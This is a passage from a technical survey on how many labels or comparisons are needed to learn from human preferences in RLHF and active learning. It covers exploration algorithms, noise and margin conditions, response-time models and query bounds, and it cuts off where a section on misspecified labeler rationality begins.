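The exponential also appears in RLHF theory for language models that collect new comparisons during training. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm, XPO, that in each round draws one response from the current model and a second from the reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), every earlier bound for this setting grew exponentially with R_max, the largest possible reward gap (2S in the notation above), and Xie and colleagues conjectured that this might be unavoidable.

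Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of opponent is a weakness of the earlier algorithms themselves, not only of their proofs. Suppose that response A has a reward 1 higher than B's and 10 higher than that of C, the reference policy's response. A beats C in 99.995% of comparisons, and B beats C in 99.988%. A learner that sees only comparisons with C must tell these two rates apart by counting C's rare wins. For an error probability of 5%, a Chernoff bound of the kind used for the majority vote gives about 157,000 comparisons for each response, or more than 300,000 in all, compared with 25 if the learner compares A with B directly.

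### SE-POPO step by step

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization (SE-POPO), is optimistic, like XPO. Among reward functions that fit the answers about equally well, both algorithms lean towards one with a favourable prediction, so the model tries responses whose quality is still uncertain. XPO's bonus favours reward functions that predict a high attainable reward, while SE-POPO's favours those that predict a high win rate against a fixed comparison policy that generates the second response.

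This change removes the division by the slope from the first half of the proof. Comparisons measure win rates directly, and a win rate never exceeds one. If the penalty for departing from the reference policy is small enough, the total shortfall in win rate against the comparison policy over T rounds is of order √(dT), with no factor of R_max.

The second half converts win rates into reward. For a given prompt, let y\* be the best response, y the learner's response and y′ the opponent's. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, then

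r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

If y\* beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 0.05, because y beats y′ at most 73% of the time. They also differ by at least 0.05 if y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, because y\* beats y′ at least half the time. In both cases, the right-hand side is at least R_max, which no loss can exceed. Otherwise, both gaps to y′ lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the slope is at least 0.149, so the loss in reward is at most seven times the difference in win rates.

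The lemma requires an opponent that is not much worse than the learner, but the reference policy may be far worse. SE-POPO therefore runs in about R_max stages and uses the output of each stage as the opponent in the next. Even a weak opponent allows some progress. If the best response would beat it 99.9% of the time, and a stage comes within 20 percentage points of that rate, the new response wins about 80% of the time, a reward lead of about 1.4. After R_max such stages, the opponent is within 1 reward unit of the best response on most prompts, so the lemma applies to the final stage.

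The final theorem gives a policy within ε of the best after about

d·R_max⁷·log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The seventh power accumulates along the way. The lemma contributes one factor of R_max to the share of prompts on which a stage fails, adding up the stages contributes a second, and each failure can cost R_max in reward. The average loss is therefore of order R_max³·√(d/T), which requires T to be of order R_max⁶·d/ε² in each of the R_max stages.

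A proof that multiplies a win-rate regret of √(dT) by exp(R_max) would instead require exp(2·R_max)·d/ε² comparisons. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is larger than exp(2·R_max) for most values of R_max below about 6.6. When R_max is 10, R_max⁷ is about 50 times smaller, and the gap grows rapidly as R_max increases. The theorem disproves the conjecture under its assumptions, but it improves the guarantee only for labelers who would prefer the worst response to the best less than about once in 700 comparisons.

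One of those assumptions is that the answer probabilities are linear in d known features, but a Bradley-Terry labeler with a linear reward has probabilities that follow a logistic curve. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to other models by replacing d with a coefficient related to the eluder dimension. They do not bound this coefficient in terms of R_max, so the extended bound could still depend on the reward scale.

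Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds, with a reward model in place of human labelers. The baselines were XPO and iterated direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. After the third round, the win rates on held-out prompts were 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that uses a different judge, the length-controlled win rates were 36.1%, 38.2% and 40.1%, in the same order. Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to choose the strength of the exploration bonus, so the wider differences on that benchmark are weaker evidence than they appear. The tested version of SE-POPO used a simplified bonus and, like the baselines, drew both responses from the current model, so the comparison tests the bonus but not the improving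 opponent.

A smaller experiment with DPO does vary the opponent. After three rounds, the win rate was 91.2% when both responses came from the current model and 89.4% when the second came from the initial model. Chen and colleagues say that the average reward differed much more. Their printed rewards for the third round contradict the text, favouring the initial model as opponent by −0.02 to −2.63. These two entries are probably swapped, because the main results list −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the current model. If so, the experiment supports the argument about weak opponents.

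### The eluder dimension and GINOP

Ben Yahmed and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry model and allow any class of reward functions. Their result depends on a new version of the eluder dimension, which Kong and Yang's bound uses to measure how far answers generalise. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 for learners that observe rewards directly. Under Russo and Van Roy's definition, the earlier answers do not determine the answer to a new question to accuracy ε if some candidate function has a total squared error of at most ε² on the earlier questions but an error above ε on the new one.

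For logistic answers, Bakhtiari and colleagues proved in 2025 that a dimension of this kind must grow with κ, even when the reward is linear. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore measure errors on the earlier questions and the new one in a way that accounts for the slope of the logistic curve. For the earlier questions, they sum the excess log loss, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true answer probabilities and the candidate's. For the new question, they use σ′(g)·(ĝ − g)², where g is the true reward gap and ĝ is the candidate's estimate. The two measures are roughly proportional for small errors, so misjudging the size of a gap adds little to either when the answer is nearly certain. With a linear reward, this "locally sensitive" dimension is of order d·log(1/ε) and does not depend on κ.

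Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps the set of reward functions that are still compatible with the answers. For each pair of options x and x′ it calculates ω(x, x′), the largest disagreement within that set about the gap between them. It then asks about the pair with the highest value of

r̂(x) + r̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where r̂ is the best-fitting reward function. The first two terms favour good options, and the third favours pairs whose gap is uncertain. Because ω is zero for two identical options, the algorithm has no reason to compare an option with itself until it is nearly sure which one is best.

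The regret of each round is at most ω for the chosen pair, so the proof must show that these disagreements shrink quickly. Lopsided pairs are the obstacle, since they reduce the disagreement slowly. But if two options differ by G in reward, their average is at least G/2 below the best, so every very lopsided comparison also costs a lot of regret. A learner with low regret cannot make many of them, and most of its comparisons take place where the slope is close to 1/4. For a linear reward the resulting regret is of order

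d√T + κd³,

up to constants and logarithms. The first term matches a lower bound from 2024 by Li and colleagues. On this basis Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as efficient statistically as observing rewards directly.

That conclusion holds for very long runs. With S = 5 and ten features, κd³ is 22 million, and d√T does not exceed it until T reaches about five trillion. Regret cannot exceed 10 per round at this reward scale, so the bound is weaker than this trivial limit for the first two million rounds. To bring the average loss below 0.1, the d√T term requires about 10,000 comparisons and the κd³ term about 220 million. This is far fewer than the five trillion implied by the earlier bounds, but the exponential term κd³ still determines the number of queries at any practical accuracy.

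GINOP performed much better in simulations than this calculation suggests. When rewards were linear or given by a neural network, it had lower regret than the competing algorithms, averaged over 20 runs of 2,000 rounds with 30 options. With a kernel reward, a flexible class of smooth functions, it roughly matched an algorithm by Kayal and colleagues (2025) whose regret bound also avoids the κ factor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give no lower bound showing that the κd³ term is necessary, so part of it may be an artifact of the proof.

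### When the exponential cost is real

Estimating the size of a large gap from choices alone takes any learner many queries, because the Fisher information limits the precision of every unbiased method. A learner that needs the size of the gap as well as its direction must therefore collect about 22,000 answers to estimate a gap of 10 to within 10%.

A learner that must work with a fixed dataset of lopsided pairs also needs many comparisons. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A with C and of B with C, the 300,000 comparisons in the earlier example are due to the data rather than a poor algorithm. A few close pairs can reduce the number needed. In a dataset where 1% of the pairs are near ties and the rest have reward gaps of 10, the near ties provide about 55 times as much information as all the other pairs together, but only about the features on which the items in those near ties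 differ.

A wider range of rewards should not increase the number of queries needed to find the best option when the learner can choose which options to compare. The learner needs only the order of the options, and a direct comparison becomes easier as the gap in reward grows. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a result of this kind for rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution. The learner compares every pair in a set of responses once and scores each response by its share of wins, without estimating the size of any gap. With M comparisons, the set can hold about √(2M) responses, and the highest-scoring one improves on the reward of a random choice by an amount of order √(log M).

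Their theorem covers both Bradley-Terry labelers and errorless labelers, for whom κ is infinite. The upper limit on the gain is the same for both, and noise changes only the constant in the guaranteed gain. The design works because it compares every response with others of all qualities, including some close to its own. A language model cannot always supply such responses, since it may rarely produce one close in quality to the best.

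That limitation leads to exponentials that do not depend on κ. Let τ again be the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues prove that DPO with new comparisons in each round can fail to find a near-optimal policy for ½·exp(1/(8τ)) rounds, which is about 134,000 for τ = 0.01. Their example has only two responses, and the reference policy produces the better one so rarely that the labeler may never see it in those rounds.

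Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that regret can grow only as log T when the objective includes this penalty, even if the learner simply acts on its current estimates. They restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which keeps κ below about 5. Their bound for general preferences contains a factor exp(1/τ) instead, because the best policy can be up to exp(1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy to give a particular response. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from the corresponding Bradley-Terry bound but keeps a factor exp(2/τ), which is about 500 million for τ = 0.1. A bound with a small κ can therefore still contain other large constants.

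### Response times as a measure of strength

A labeler who always prefers A to B gives no hint of how strong the preference is, but may give one by answering quickly. Psychologists describe this with drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version. The evidence starts at zero, drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap g, and is subject to random fluctuations. The labeler chooses the first option if it reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a. This gives

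P(first option) = σ(2ag) and average decision time = a·tanh(ag)/g.

The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. A more cautious labeler has a higher threshold a, and is therefore slower but more accurate. If choices are coded as +1 or −1, their average is tanh(ag). Dividing this by the average time cancels the tanh factor and gives g/a, which is proportional to the reward gap g however large the gap is.

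The table applies the variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues to one pair of options with a = 1. The last two columns give the number of answers needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 10%.

| Reward gap | Labeler is right | Average decision time | Answers, choices alone | Answers, with response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 510 | 430 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
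| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 350 | 52 |
| 3.5 | 99.9% | 0.29 | 2,200 | 29 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 22,000 | 20 |

Response times add little information when the reward gap between two options is small. When the gap is large, the choice is almost certain, but the response time keeps falling as the gap grows, so it still gives information about the gap's size.

Li and colleagues (2024) combined choices with response times to learn a linear reward when the learner selects its questions. Sawarni and colleagues also use both, but with datasets the learner did not choose. They report that, for a linear reward, the variance of the usual estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the variance of their estimate grows only linearly. The difference is exponential only if the dataset has too few pairs with similar rewards. If one feature determines the reward and the gaps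 within pairs follow a bell curve around zero, their formulas imply that the variance grows with the cube of the reward scale for choices alone and roughly linearly when response times are included.

Most pairs in such a dataset appear only once, so the learner can't average the response times for each pair and must estimate the average from other pairs. An error in that estimate would carry over to the reward estimate. Sawarni and colleagues first fit rough models of the reward and the response times, and then minimise a corrected loss in which small errors in either model cancel to first order. If the errors in both models shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of answers, the final estimate is asymptotically as accurate as if the learner had known the average time for every pair. They tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

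*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same ratio for a model that must adapt to a new type of person from examples in its input, without further training. It proves that choices alone are not enough for every possible reward, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

A recorded response time includes the time the labeler spends reading, which may vary from text to text. At a gap of 5, the average decision time in the table is 0.20, so an unnoticed extra 0.10 for reading would lower the simple ratio from 5 to 3.3. Sawarni and colleagues report that their corrected loss is much less sensitive to such an error. The error still has the largest effect at large gaps, because the decision takes up the smallest part of the recorded time there.

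## Margin conditions and the cost of near ties

When two options are almost equally good, response times add little information, and the learner needs many answers to find out which option is better. At a margin of 0.001, a majority vote takes about 1.5 million answers to reach 95% confidence. A theorem that guarantees a modest number of queries must either exclude such questions, or limit how often they occur and show that the learner can tolerate mistakes on them.

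### Bounded noise and Tsybakov noise

The margin of a question z is Δ(z) = |f\*(z) − 1/2|, where f\*(z) is the probability that the labeler answers "good" or, in a comparison, prefers the first option.

Bounded noise, which statisticians also call Massart noise, requires a single positive number Δ such that

Δ(z) > Δ for every question z.

Tsybakov noise allows margins arbitrarily close to zero but limits their share. For some constants c and ρ,

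P(Δ(z) ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ρ for every t > 0,

where P refers to the distribution from which the questions come. If t becomes ten times smaller, the permitted share of questions with a margin below t becomes ten times smaller when ρ = 1 and a hundred times smaller when ρ = 2. At ρ = 0 the condition excludes nothing, and as ρ grows it approaches bounded noise.

Notation for the exponent varies between papers. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, study a learner that requests labels for items from a large pool. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study one that sees situations one at a time and decides immediately whether to ask. The table converts their notation, and Kong and Yang's, to the notation above.

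| Paper | How it measures a near tie | Exponent in the paper | Value of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Yang | Distance from one half, Δ(z) | α, between 0 and 1 | α |
| Sekhari and colleagues | Top answer's probability minus the runner-up's, which is 2Δ(z) for two answers | ρ | ρ |
| Hanneke and Yang | Distance from one half, Δ(z) | α/(1−α) | α/(1−α) |

An α of 1/2 therefore means ρ = 1/2 in Kong and Yang's paper and ρ = 1 in Hanneke and Yang's. Hanneke and Yang also write β for the labeler's largest error probability, so their β is 1/2 − Δ and is unrelated to rationality.

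### From reward gaps to margins

For a Bradley-Terry labeler, the margin of a comparison with reward gap g is

σ(βg) − 1/2 = ½·tanh(βg/2), for g ≥ 0.

Bounded noise is then equivalent to a minimum reward gap. If the rewards of any two options differ by at least 0.2, the margin Δ is about 0.05 at β = 1 and about 0.23 at β = 5. Query bounds grow as 1/Δ², so they are about 21 times smaller for the more rational labeler. For very small gaps the factor would be 25, because Δ is then proportional to β.

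Assuming a smallest gap between options is reasonable for a short menu of clearly different options, but the assumption fails quickly as the menu grows. If 100 options have rewards spread at random between 0 and 1, the closest of their 4,950 pairs typically differs by about 0.0001. At β = 1, that pair's margin Δ is about 0.000025, so 1/Δ² is about 1.6 billion. Doubling the number of options makes the smallest gap about four times smaller and 1/Δ² about sixteen times larger.

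Tsybakov noise describes this situation better. A margin is at most t when the gap is at most (2/β)·artanh(2t), which is close to 4t/β for small t. If the gap sizes have a continuous distribution with density p near zero, the share of comparisons with a margin below t is about 4pt/β. This is the Tsybakov condition with ρ = 1, and β affects only the constant. For example, if the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 16% of comparisons have a margin below 0.05 at β = 1, and about 3% at β = 5.

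The exponent ρ depends on which options the learner shows. Suppose a robot's reward falls with the square of the distance between its speed and the ideal speed, and the learner compares random speeds with the ideal one. The reward gap is then below t when the random speed is within √t of the ideal, so ρ = 1/2 and near ties are more common. With k settings to adjust instead of one, ρ is k/2. If a fixed share of pairs tie exactly, no ρ above zero satisfies the condition, because the probability of a gap below t is at least that share however small t is.

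A learner can also create near ties by improving. If the reward gaps between its attempts shrink to a tenth of their former size, the density p of gaps near zero rises tenfold. This increases the share of near ties as much as a tenfold drop in β would.

### How Kong and Yang remove ε from the query count

While exploring, Kong and Yang's agent gives itself a bonus for state-action pairs it has seldom visited. The algorithm then draws up a separate list of questions for each step of the episode. For a recorded pair z it computes

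b(z) = the largest |f(z) − f′(z)|,

where f and f′ range over models of the labeler whose total squared disagreement on the pairs already listed is at most R². The allowance R² covers the error that unlucky answers could cause in the fitted model, and it grows in proportion to dim, up to logarithms. The algorithm adds the pair with the largest b(z) to the list and repeats.

None of these steps uses the labeler's answers, so the algorithm can finish the list of questions and submit it in one batch. It then fits a model f̃ to the answers by least squares and rounds f̃ to the nearest member of a finite set of models, spaced closely enough that rounding changes no probability by more than Δ/2. An action counts as good if its rounded probability exceeds one half. The rounding simplifies the proof by keeping the number of possible reward functions finite, and Kong and Yang believe a finer analysis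 could avoid the rounding.

The query count follows from a limit on large disagreements. By the definition of the eluder dimension, at most

(R²/x² + 1)·dim

of the listed pairs can have had b(z) above x when the algorithm chose them. Setting x = Δ/2 shows that after about 4·dim·R²/Δ² choices, no recorded pair has b(z) above Δ/2. One factor of dim comes from this limit and the other from R², which gives dim²/Δ² per step and H·dim²/Δ² for an episode of H steps.

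With high probability, f̃ is then within Δ/2 of f\* on every recorded pair. Rounding adds at most Δ/2, so the total error is at most Δ, which is smaller than the margin of any question. For any ε, the learned probability is therefore on the correct side of one half for every recorded pair, including those the labeler never saw.

The simulations used an environment with 20 states, episodes of two steps and a labeler whose probabilities were linear in five features. At Δ = 0.05, the learner needed about 70 queries with the greedy list to reach a policy within 0.02 of the best, and about 200 with pairs drawn at random from the same records. Without its constants and logarithms, the bound H·dim²/Δ² is 20,000 for these values, far more than the algorithm needed here.

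Kong and Yang fixed the number of queries at 100 and varied Δ by removing states that violated the margin condition. The tenfold drop in error between Δ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.1 therefore shows the effect of removing more near ties, not of using a more careful labeler, although the theorem treats the two cases alike.

The algorithm needs Δ to set the length of the list. An extension tries Δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and reruns the procedure each time. It accepts a value Δ′ once the fitted probabilities of all recorded pairs are more than Δ′/2 away from one half, which guarantees that the labels are correct even if Δ′ is not the true margin. The search adds only a logarithmic factor if a positive margin exists. But if the agent has recorded an exact tie, the fitted probability of that pair stays within Δ′/2 of one half for every Δ′, so the search never ends and each round uses four times as many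 queries as the last. A single near tie with a margin of 0.001 would set the query count for the entire pool.

Kong and Yang also extend the theorem to ratings on a scale of n + 1 equally spaced values from 0 to 1. The true reward is the labeler's average rating, rounded to the nearest value on the scale, so a near tie is an average close to any of the n rounding boundaries. The boundaries are 1/n apart, so an average between two of them has a margin of at most 1/(2n). On a five-point scale, 1/Δ² is therefore at least 64, compared with a minimum of 4 for yes-or-no answers.

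### The same algorithm under Tsybakov noise

In an appendix, Kong and Yang replace bounded noise with the Tsybakov condition and run the same algorithm with

Δ = (cK)^(−1/ρ),

where K is the number of practice episodes. At this threshold, the probability of meeting a question with a margin below Δ is less than 1/K at each step of an episode. Over K episodes, the agent therefore records only a handful of such pairs, and the algorithm labels all the others correctly.

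They describe the resulting query complexity as similar to that under bounded noise, but it depends on ε. Substituting the new Δ into H·dim²/Δ² gives

H·dim²·(cK)^(2/ρ),

and since K grows as 1/ε², the number of queries grows as ε^(−4/ρ). The paper restricts ρ to at most 1, so the growth is at least 1/ε⁴. Asking at every step of every practice episode takes H·K queries, which grows only as 1/ε². With 2,000 episodes, c = 1 and ρ = 1, the Tsybakov bound allows 4 million queries per step, multiplied by dim², compared with 2,000 per step for asking every time.

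Kong and Yang use asking every time as their benchmark for standard reinforcement learning. The benchmark assumes that the learner observes the reward whenever it asks, whereas their labeler gives one answer that may be wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that asking once about each recorded pair would be enough, but it does show that the Tsybakov theorem is no evidence of a saving in queries.

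Part of the growth comes from using a stricter threshold than the policy needs. Suppose the learner accepts wrong labels on every pair with a margin below Δ. At each step, any policy meets such pairs with probability at most c·Δ^ρ, and each wrong label misstates the reward by 1, so the error in its total reward is at most H·c·Δ^ρ. Keeping this error below ε requires a Δ of about (ε/(cH))^(1/ρ), and the number of queries then grows as ε^(−2/ρ). When ρ = 1, this is no better than the 1/ε² growth from asking every time, even though this rough calculation ignores pairs the agent never recorded.

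The Tsybakov condition in the theorem is also stronger than it looks, because it must hold under every policy. In a deterministic environment, some policy reaches any given reachable pair with certainty. If that pair has margin t, the probability of a margin of at most t is 1 under that policy, so c·t^ρ must exceed 1. No reachable pair can then have a margin below c^(−1/ρ). This is the bounded noise condition, so the original theorem applies with no dependence on ε. The Tsybakov version covers new cases only when randomness in the environment prevents every policy from reaching the near ties reliably.

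### What a mistake on a near tie costs

Because Kong and Yang's reward is binary, an action the labeler approves of 51% of the time has a reward of 1, and an action the labeler approves of 49% of the time has a reward of 0. The labeler can hardly tell the two apart, but choosing the second over the first loses the learner as much reward as choosing the worst action over the best.

In most other models, a mistake on a near tie costs little. A Bradley-Terry labeler is close to a coin toss only when the rewards are close, so choosing the worse option loses only the small gap between them. The difference changes the number of queries a great deal. Let the learner settle every question with a margin above t, which takes on the order of 1/t² answers, and guess on the rest. If a wrong guess costs an amount proportional to the margin, the average loss is at most about

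(share of near ties) × (cost of each) = c·t^ρ × t = c·t^(ρ+1).

An average loss of ε then allows t to be about ε^(1/(ρ+1)), so the number of queries grows as ε^(−2/(ρ+1)). If each wrong guess counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is c·t^ρ, so t has to be about ε^(1/ρ) and the number of queries grows as ε^(−2/ρ).

The table compares the growth rates at ε = 0.01 and omits all constants and logarithms. The second column is for a learner that requests a label for every item it sees, when the loss from each mistake equals the margin.

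| ρ | Label everything | Choose questions, mistakes cost the margin | Choose questions, mistakes cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2,200 | 460 | 100,000,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 460 | 22 | 100 |

Kong and Yang's Tsybakov theorem corresponds to the squares of the numbers in the last column.

Suppose the loss and the gap are both measured in units of reward, the gaps again have density p near zero, and the learner guesses whenever the gap is below γ. The average loss is then at most pγ²/2, so a loss of ε allows γ = √(2ε/p). For normally distributed gaps with a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.01, γ is about 0.16. Settling a question with that gap takes about 960 answers at β = 1 and about 40 at β = 5. The count falls roughly as 1/β², but β doesn't change how it grows with 1/ε.

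### Deciding question by question

Sekhari and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm called SAGE. In each round, the learner sees a situation, predicts which answer the labeler is more likely to give, and may then query the labeler for an actual answer. Regret counts how many more wrong predictions the learner makes, on average, than someone who knew f\*. With two possible answers, predicting the less likely one at margin Δ(z) therefore adds 2Δ(z) to the regret.

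SAGE queries the labeler only when the estimated margin is small compared with the remaining uncertainty about it. In other rounds, the uncertainty is too small for the true margin to have the opposite sign from the estimate, so the prediction is correct. All the regret therefore comes from rounds with a query.

Let m = 2Δ(z), let ε be any threshold for m, and let T_ε be the number of rounds in which m is at most ε. These near ties add at most ε·T_ε to the regret. In the other rounds, a wrong prediction means that the estimate of m had the wrong sign, so it was off by at least m. Since m exceeds ε, the cost m is at most m²/ε, and therefore at most the squared estimation error divided by ε. The total squared error over all queries grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds for a linear model, and for a finite set of candidate models it is about the logarithm of their number. Leaving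 out such factors,

regret ≤ ε·T_ε + 1/ε, and queries ≤ T_ε + dim/ε².

Both bounds hold for whichever ε makes them smallest, and the algorithm doesn't need that value as an input. Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on queries for learners that guarantee low regret. It grows as one over the square of the margin and includes a measure of complexity closely related to dim, so both factors reflect the difficulty of the problem, not just the design of SAGE.

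When situations are drawn independently from one distribution, a variant of SAGE adapts to Tsybakov noise without knowing c or ρ. Under this noise condition, near ties occur in about T·ε^ρ of T rounds, and the best ε is about T^(−1/(ρ+2)). Regret then grows as T^(1/(ρ+2)) and the number of queries as T^(2/(ρ+2)).

With ρ = 1 and a million rounds, ε is 0.01. About 10,000 rounds are near ties, and the learner may query the labeler in all of them, plus on the order of 10,000 others. A mistake in a near tie adds at most 0.01 to the regret, so together the near ties add at most about 100. If each mistake added 1, as with a binary reward, they could add as much as 10,000.

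These rates agree with the earlier calculation. When the average regret per round, T^(−(ρ+1)/(ρ+2)), equals a target accuracy ε, the number of queries is ε^(−2/(ρ+1)).

### The best possible rates

Hanneke and Yang study the fewest labels with which any learner could reach accuracy ε. Their learner knows only that the correct answers follow some rule in a given class, such as "good above a certain threshold". They measure the size of the class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of items that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. Accuracy ε means that the learned rule's error rate in predicting the labeler's answers is at most ε higher than the best rule's.

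For ρ up to 1, the number of labels required grows as

d·ε^(−2/(ρ+1)),

up to logarithms and the constant in the Tsybakov condition, and a matching lower bound shows that no learner can do better. Labelling everything takes ε^(−(ρ+2)/(ρ+1)), so a learner that chooses its questions saves a factor of ε^(−ρ/(ρ+1)). For reward gaps with an ordinary continuous distribution, ρ is 1 and the saving is a factor of 10 at ε = 0.01. Earlier analyses had found such savings only for some classes of rules.

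To get this rate, the learner must avoid using too many labels on the noisiest items. Hanneke and Yang's method is based on repeating a question until one answer has a clear lead, but in their model a repeated request returns the same label. The learner therefore divides the items into cells where the correct answer is almost always the same, and requests labels for neighbouring items instead. It also limits how many labels it uses in cells where the answers stay close to evenly split. Zhao and Jun's greedy algorithm similarly drops each pair once it is settled, so the hardest pair doesn't determine how much effort goes into the others. Kong and Yang's one-batch list can't adjust this way because it doesn't change in response to answers.

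When ρ is above 1, near ties are rare enough that the structure of the class matters more. Hanneke and Yang measure this structure with the star number. This is the size of the largest set of items for which some rule in the class has, for each item, an alternative that disagrees with it on that item and no other in the set. If the star number is infinite, a learner would have to check every item to exclude all the alternatives.

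Thresholds on a line have a star number of 2, while intervals have an infinite star number. Suppose a labeler approves of a robot's speed only within some unknown interval between 0 and 10 metres per second. If the labeler rejects 3, 5 and 7, the approved interval could still be a narrow one around 6. The learner can ignore intervals that contain less than a share ε of the speeds it will meet, but searching for the others takes on the order of 1/ε queries. For the hardest classes with an infinite star number, the count therefore stays at about 1/ε however large ρ becomes. For such a class, the 22 queries in the last row of the table would become 100.

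The same limit applies under bounded noise. In the notation used here, Hanneke and Yang's upper bound is of order

min(s/Δ², d/(Δ·ε)),

where s is the star number. It is almost free of ε when s is finite, but for intervals, or for linear rules with at least two features, it grows as 1/ε however reliable the labeler is. A minimum margin alone therefore doesn't remove ε from the query count.

Kong and Yang can remove the dependence on ε even with many features because they make a stronger assumption about the answers. In their linear model, the labeler's *probability* of saying "good" is a linear function of the features, so an answer about one action also gives information about how approval changes towards other actions. Hanneke and Yang allow the probability to jump from 20% to 80% at the edge of the acceptable region and stay flat elsewhere, in which case answers far from the edge don't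 help locate it. The result without ε therefore depends as much on realizability in a model family of low eluder dimension as on the margin.

### Comparisons without a known gap

AURORA, the comparison algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, also does not need the margin as an input. In each round it keeps all preference functions that fit the answers so far and lists every action that is best under at least one of them. If the list contains only one action, the learner plays it without requesting a comparison. Otherwise it draws two actions from the list and requests a comparison between them. It draws uniformly at random at first, then gives more weight to the actions that look better once its estimated regret has grown large.

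Because Δ never enters these rules, the learner needs no estimate of it. In the proof, Δ is the smallest gap in the preference function between the best action and any other, which for a Bradley-Terry labeler is a reward gap and not a distance from one half. As long as two or more actions remain on the list, the surviving functions disagree about some gap by at least Δ, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen. Apart from logarithmic terms, the number of queries in T rounds is at most

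min(T, A³·dim²/Δ²),

where A is the number of actions. With ten actions, dim = 10 and a reward gap of 0.2, the second term is 2.5 million, so the theorem guarantees a saving only in longer runs. The lower bound in the same paper is of order A/Δ², or 250 for these values, which is 10,000 times smaller.

The bound changes more when there is no smallest gap. It becomes the smaller of T and

T_ε²/A + A³·dim²/ε²,

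for the best choice of ε, where T_ε now counts the rounds in which the best two actions differ by at most ε. SAGE's bound contains T_ε itself, while this one contains its square. If the gaps have a continuous distribution, T_ε is about c·T·ε, and the two terms add up to at least 2c·A·dim·T whatever ε is. Unless c is very small, this exceeds T, so the theorem permits a query in every round. More generally, the bound grows as T^(2/(ρ+1)) and improves on asking every time only if ρ is greater than 1. Sekhari and colleagues point out that T_ε is small under Tsybakov noise, but for this algorithm it must be smaller than ordinary continuous rewards would make it.

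The squared term also appears in one version of Sekhari and colleagues' selective-sampling problem, where the learner proposes an action and the labeler says only whether it matches the one they would have chosen. The query bound falls from T_ε² to T_ε in its dependence on this term if the learner may ask about a second action in the same round without that action counting towards regret. The learner can then explore with one action and use its best guess for the other. Developers who collect comparisons offline can often show the labeler options that no user will receive, so they may be able to avoid the squared term too, though neither paper proves this for comparisons.

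### Near ties in tasks with several steps

Even without a binary reward, a near tie can cause large regret if the labeler's uncertainty doesn't reflect how much the choice matters. This can happen in imitation learning, where the labeler suggests actions and the learner tries to do as well as the labeler's most probable choices would. A driver may be equally likely to brake or swerve even though one of the two would cause a crash. In the theorem of Sekhari and colleagues for this setting, each near tie can increase the regret by as much as H, the full reward of an episode, because one mistaken action can change every situation that follows. In a single-step problem, a near tie adds at most ε.

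Sekhari and colleagues' theorem compensates for this by counting near ties only on the route the labeler would follow by always making its most probable choice. Human drivers are usually sure what to do in the traffic they normally meet, but they may hesitate in emergencies created by a clumsy learner. Kong and Yang's bounded noise condition would require a clear answer in every such emergency. Sekhari and colleagues don't count those hesitations if good driving would have avoided the situation.

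A large margin doesn't guarantee that a learner needs little feedback if it can't choose where to ask. Sekhari and colleagues construct tasks in which the labeler's probabilities of choosing the top two actions always differ by more than 25 percentage points along its preferred route. A learner that only watches recordings of the labeler acting still needs on the order of 2^H of them, where H is the number of steps in the task. This is because the labeler's errors accumulate within a recording: someone who picks the right one of two actions 62.5% of the time gets 20 steps in a row right about once in 12,000 attempts. A learner that can choose the situations in which it queries the labeler avoids this exponential growth.

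In another extension, there are several labelers, and the learner queries them all at once and combines their answers by a known rule, such as a majority vote among those whose margin exceeds a set level. A situation then counts as a near tie only if small errors in the estimated probabilities could change the combined answer, so one labeler's confidence can make up for another's near tie. For example, one driver may be sure about motorways and another about city streets. However, the learner has to estimate a separate model for each labeler, and the corresponding terms in the regret and query bounds add up over all labelers.

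Asking for comparisons makes the margin again reflect how much the choice of action matters. In the imitation-learning version of AURORA, the labeler compares two actions by the total reward that would follow each one if the labeler took over afterwards. If braking prevents the crash, the gap in reward between braking and swerving is large and the labeler's answer is reliable. This assumes that the labeler can foresee how the rest of the episode would go.

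## What happens when the assumed rationality is wrong

Suppose a labeler's true coefficient is β and the learner assumes β̂ instead. Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the reward, so with unlimited answers about a pair with reward gap g, the learner settles on a gap of

ĝ = (β/β̂)·g.

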